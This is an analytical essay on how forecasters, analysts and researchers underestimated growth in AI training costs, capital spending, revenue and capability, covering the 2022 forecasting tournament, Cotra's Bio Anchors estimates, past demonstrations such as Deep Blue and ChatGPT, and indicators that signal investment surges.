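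According to Hadshar, one team thought that training costs had been "stuck" at around $10 million for several years. Another saw Meta and Google cutting costs and wrote that the days of "easy money" might be over. It also took DeepMind's recent research to mean that a shortage of text would keep language models small, and expected GPT-4 to be not much larger than DeepMind's Chinchilla. Those who forecast higher spending mentioned competition between rich companies, revenue from AI products and a possible government megaproject. Hadshar's summary includes no argument that a public demonstration might change investors' minds. Discussion didn't improve the forecasts either, since the experts started out much higher and lowered theirs after hearing the others.

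### How much of the miss was surprise

Part of the error existed before ChatGPT was released. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, at an estimated cost of between $43 million and $78 million, so the superforecasters' figure for the end of 2024 was already too low when they submitted it. They could not have corrected this part of the error by understanding investors better, because it came from not knowing a company secret.

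A forecaster who knew only about PaLM, which cost Google about $10 million in April 2022, could have extended a trend for the 2.7 years to the end of 2024. The forecast would have depended heavily on which trend they chose.

| Yearly growth in the cost of the largest run | Where the rate comes from | Forecast for the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.34-fold | Low end of the range in a 2023 Epoch AI model | $22 million |
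| 1.91-fold | High end of the same range | $58 million |
| 2.4-fold | Cottier and colleagues' estimate for the years since 2016 | $110 million |
| 3.1-fold | An earlier estimate by Cottier for 2009–2022 | $210 million |

At 3.1-fold growth, the trend alone explains the whole miss. At 2.4-fold growth, it explains about two-thirds. It triples the superforecasters' $35 million forecast and leaves a factor of 1.8 that GPT-4, errors in the cost estimates and any effect of ChatGPT must together explain.

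In the superforecasters' defence, their $35 million forecast fell between the two slower projections, and researchers published all four rates after the tournament had closed. The best-known trend at the time came from a 2018 OpenAI analysis in which compute doubled every few months. One team calculated that the largest experiment of 2021 would have had to cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion to stay on that trend. GPT-3 had cost about $5 million. The superforecasters therefore had good reason to distrust the trend, but not to expect growth of 6% to 11% a year for the next 25 years.

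The tournament is poor evidence of how much ChatGPT added to the largest training runs, because Gemini Ultra's training compute was close to the old trend and Google could have paid for it without a surge in investment. The forecasts mostly show that even careful forecasters expected too little growth.

The same people also underestimated AI on questions unrelated to money. By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute had outcomes for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to four AI results that occurred, three benchmark scores and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Subject experts had given them 24.6%. Both groups expected too much of clean hydrogen and of machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

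Forecasters also underestimated AI progress before ChatGPT. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes contests that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt followed from 2021 to 2023, in which superforecasters and AI experts predicted scores on AI benchmarks. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the actual score was far into the upper tail of their predictions. The AI experts had adjusted by the second year, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

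Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament did no better than an algorithm that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. Many of the 38 questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which such simple algorithms tend to predict well. But for the cost of training runs, assuming no change would have been even less accurate than the superforecasters' predictions.

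### Cotra's billion-dollar run

In her 2020 Bio Anchors framework, Ajeya Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra started from what companies could afford. Google and others had the money, and she thought excitement about deep learning would lead several of them to spend a few hundred million dollars on experiments that brought in little revenue. Many participants in the XPT forecasting tournament instead started from the current cost and multiplied it by a modest amount.

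Cotra's first dates for expensive training runs were much too early. She thought it quite likely that someone would complete a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. GPT-3 cost $5 million to $12 million, and PaLM cost about $10 million in 2022. Cotra expected the largest runs to stay secret, so published models can't fully settle how far off she was, but her 2021 figure looks about eight times too high.

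Her forecast of $1 billion was closer. If "by 2025" means the start of that year, she was about five times too high, nearly as far off as the superforecasters, who were too low. If it means the end of the year, she was about two times too high. She was roughly right about how much companies would be willing to spend, but expected them to become willing too soon.

Cotra had correctly seen that companies could spend far more on training runs, but she revised her forecast in the wrong direction just before they began to do so. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, she lowered her odds of a $1 billion training run by 2025 because the fall in technology shares had made it seem less likely.

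Cotra's forecast of spending after 2025 may soon prove too low. She expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years until 2040, or grow 1.4-fold a year. Spending has recently grown 2.4-fold a year, and the next generation of runs could cost between $1 billion and $10 billion.

Errors about spending matter because forecasts of capability depend on spending estimates. Hadshar put the tournament's answers into a 2023 Epoch AI model that estimates when developers will be able to afford enough compute for *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the economy profoundly. With Epoch AI's own inputs, the median date was 2036. The experts' answers gave 2052 and the superforecasters' gave 2065. Different estimates of spending growth contributed most to the gap, followed closely by different estimates of algorithmic progress. A similar exercise with Cotra's model moved her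 2050 date to about 2090.

### What stock analysts expected

Stock analysts track capital spending professionally and talk to the companies that do it. They reportedly expected the large cloud companies to increase this spending by about 20% in both 2024 and 2025, but it rose 56% in 2024 and 73% in 2025, according to the Vanguard totals.

Growth of 20% would have brought the companies' spending to $185 billion in 2024, but they spent $241 billion. In 2025 it would have brought spending to $289 billion, but they spent $416 billion. The analysts may have followed a slightly different group of companies. The second miss is harder to excuse because the analysts had just seen a year of very fast growth.

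Even the first forecast came late, at the start of 2024, when ChatGPT was 13 months old and quarterly spending on Nvidia's AI chips had already more than tripled. The forecast of 20% growth was close to the 2022 rate, as if 2023 had been an exception.

A cruder method, assuming that each year's growth would match the previous year's, would have done worse than the analysts at the turning point in 2024 but better once the surge was under way. It would have predicted a small fall in 2024 and $377 billion in 2025, which was $39 billion too low.

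### Was money harder to predict than capability?

In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people took a survey about what AI would do by the end of 2025. They forecast benchmark scores well but predicted only about half the actual revenue. The table gives the medians from Epoch AI's review of the survey. The last column shows the expected gain as a percentage of the actual gain, so anything below 100% is an underestimate.

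| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Expected gain ÷ actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
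| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |

The revenue figures are annualised (one month's revenue multiplied by 12). The forecasts were too low partly because the survey gave forecasters a starting figure based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. Epoch AI puts the actual figure at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. If the forecasters had applied the same 3.4-fold growth to that number, they would have predicted $21.8 billion and expected 64% of the actual gain. That is still a large underestimate, but no worse than their forecast for Cybench.

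These forecasters were also an unusual group. Most came from an AI newsletter's audience, and half expected machines to do every human task better and more cheaply by 2030. They still underestimated revenue, which many of them assumed would double or triple over a year in which it grew 4.8-fold.

Cotra, who came third in the survey, made the same mistakes. She wrote on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. For the end of 2026, she predicted a score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a time horizon of 24 hours and annualised revenue of $110 billion. By November, the best model had scored 174, and GPT-6 Astra's time horizon was about a working week. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July. Her revenue forecast was probably still too low even after she corrected for her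 earlier error, though her range extended to $300 billion.

Other groups forecast capability much less accurately. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The writer Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and later compared its forecasts with what happened. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he writes that superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts were closer but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders expected slightly faster progress than occurred.

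AI revenue and capabilities both reached forecast levels months or years early. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that at least five months early. Most forecasters had expected AI to succeed 80% of the time at three-hour tasks by the end of 2026, which it did in April, eight months early. Todd's forecast for FrontierMath was higher than most, at 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and they reached 94% by September 2026, more than three years ahead of his schedule.

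The worst forecast on Todd's list was also about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those problems in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than the median forecast. The revenue and spending forecasts in his article were all off by much less.

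By contrast, people who expected extremely fast progress have tended to overestimate its pace. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised that estimate to about 75% in July. But the scenario projected annualised revenue of $38 billion for the leading company in September 2026, well below the roughly $65 billion that Todd estimates for Anthropic at that time.

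Revenue was not consistently harder to predict than capability. People who followed AI closely and expected a lot from it were roughly right about capability and too low on revenue, while most others were too low on both and sometimes missed capability by more than revenue. Todd's review covers only 18 months of very fast progress, when any cautious forecaster would do badly. He attributes his own errors to not knowing in early 2025 whether the faster pace of 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. The analysts who expected 20% growth in capex seem to have trusted the old trend even more.

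### Demonstrations that released little money

People remember AlexNet and ChatGPT partly because investment followed them. A forecaster who sees a striking new result needs to know how often investment follows such results, which requires also counting the ones that didn't attract it.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. The win made headlines around the world, but IBM retired the machine and companies didn't rush into AI. In February 2011 another IBM system, Watson, beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. IBM then spent heavily on selling Watson to hospitals and other customers, but its rivals didn't race to catch up, and in 2022 IBM sold much of the health business.

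Several game-playing programs were as impressive as AlphaGo but attracted less money. In 2017 Libratus beat leading poker professionals, and AlphaZero taught itself chess, Go and shogi. In 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2, and DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top rank of human players in StarCraft II. The tournament team that thought training costs had stopped rising noticed that AlphaZero and PaLM cost roughly the same to train, though they were more than four years apart. If that is right, none of these programs led anyone to pay for a much more expensive training run before 2022. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, but OpenAI also published GPT-2 that year, so the games may have had little to do with the investment.

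Deep Blue's methods were hard to apply to other problems. It relied on chips designed for chess and on rules that experts had tuned by hand, whereas other teams could use AlexNet's design on ordinary graphics cards for almost any kind of image. Customers found that Watson's skill at quiz questions was a poor predictor of how well it could help doctors, though it had seemed more general than Deep Blue. The later game programs needed a simulator to play millions of games in, and few businesses have one. They also came after AlphaGo, so investors who already believed that this approach worked for games learned little from them.

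These explanations are easy to find afterwards, because with so few cases one can always find some feature that separates the demonstrations that led to surges from those that did not. The explanations also have exceptions. Governments responded to AlphaGo with large programmes even though it had the same defects as later game-playing systems, and large companies were slow to respond to GPT-3 even though it was general. Free public access best distinguishes ChatGPT from GPT-3, but that is a single comparison.

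By a rough count, only one of eleven celebrated results, ChatGPT, was followed within a year by a large rise in chip purchases. The other ten are Deep Blue, Watson, AlexNet, AlphaGo, Libratus, AlphaZero, OpenAI Five, AlphaStar, GPT-3 and o1. A looser standard could raise the count to four by including AlexNet, after which companies gradually moved into AI research; AlphaGo, which was followed by government programmes; and o1, after which laboratories redirected computing they mostly already had. Counting less famous results would lower the share further, so the next impressive demonstration probably has a less than even chance of setting off a surge.

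### Separating size from date

A single forecast of next year's spending combines judgements about how much a demonstration would increase spending and whether one will happen in time. Suppose the largest training run will cost $100 million next year without a demonstration and $300 million with one, and the chance of a demonstration is 15%. The median forecast is $100 million, which will be $200 million too low 15% of the time even if all three numbers are right. The average is $130 million, which won't be the actual cost in either case. Publishing all three numbers is more useful because others can check each one separately.

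Forecasters can estimate the size of a surge fairly well from company budgets. Cotra's estimate from budgets was within a factor of two by the end of 2025. Jones also used budgets in 2020, but he wrongly predicted huge projects within months. Dates are much harder to predict, because in the bandit model even a forecaster who knows every number will usually give a surge low odds in any particular year. Yamashita's date for superhuman Go was nearly right only because a large team he hadn't foreseen arrived in time.

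Forecasters can also make their capability forecasts conditional on spending. They might predict the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the end of 2028 if the largest training run has cost more than $5 billion by then, and again if it has cost less. If the prediction is wrong, it will be clear whether they misjudged the spending or the capability it would produce. The 2022 tournament would have given no credit to someone who correctly predicted what a $190 million model could do but expected nobody to pay for one.

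However, the difference between two such predictions includes more than the effect of the money. Companies are most likely to spend $5 billion on a model if the $1 billion models turned out very well, so AI would probably be better in that case even without the extra spending. To estimate the effect of the money alone, a forecaster has to imagine the same research results with a larger or smaller budget.

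### Indicators to watch

Once a surge has begun, several figures show it before better models come out.

| Indicator | When it changes | Approximate notice before better models |
|---|---|---|
| Chip orders and sales | Within about six months of the demonstration, judging by ChatGPT | About a year |
| Companies' spending guidance | At quarterly results, for the year ahead | One to two years |
| Data-centre construction | When companies sign contracts or break ground | Two to three years or more |

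Chip orders gave the clearest signal in 2023. On 24 May, less than six months after ChatGPT's release, Nvidia told investors to expect revenue of $11 billion in the next quarter, about 50% more than analysts had forecast. Given the usual delay between buying chips and releasing a model, anyone who believed the announcement had about a year's notice of the 2024 models.

Rental prices for existing chips can also move quickly, and they help distinguish a rise in demand from a rise in supply. In July 2026, Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reported that renting an H100, a chip from 2022, had become 50% more expensive since December. Older chips normally get cheaper, and the world's computing power was tripling every year, so demand must have been growing even faster. Such a rise also suggests that part of any extra spending will go on higher prices.

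Spending guidance extends further into the future but was less reliable at the start of the surge. The large cloud companies' total capex showed no sign of the surge in 2023. Guidance has been more useful since then, although companies sometimes revise it, as Microsoft did in 2026 when suppliers delivered late.

None of these indicators would have helped in October 2022, when Nvidia's sales of AI chips were flat and technology companies were cutting costs. The best public clue was a news report on 21 October, ten days before the tournament closed, that OpenAI was in advanced talks with Microsoft about new funding. But the report concerned only one company's plans and contained no hint of a chatbot that OpenAI had not yet decided to release.

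Construction gives forecasters the longest notice, mainly of how much computing power companies can have. A demonstration next year would do little to bring forward the data centres that Meta will start leasing in 2028 and 2029. The supply of chip-making equipment responds even more slowly. Wiblin reports that the number of machines printing advanced chips is growing by only about 20% a year. So even if forecasters can't say when the next demonstration will come, they can estimate how much new computing power the resulting investment could buy in the first two years.
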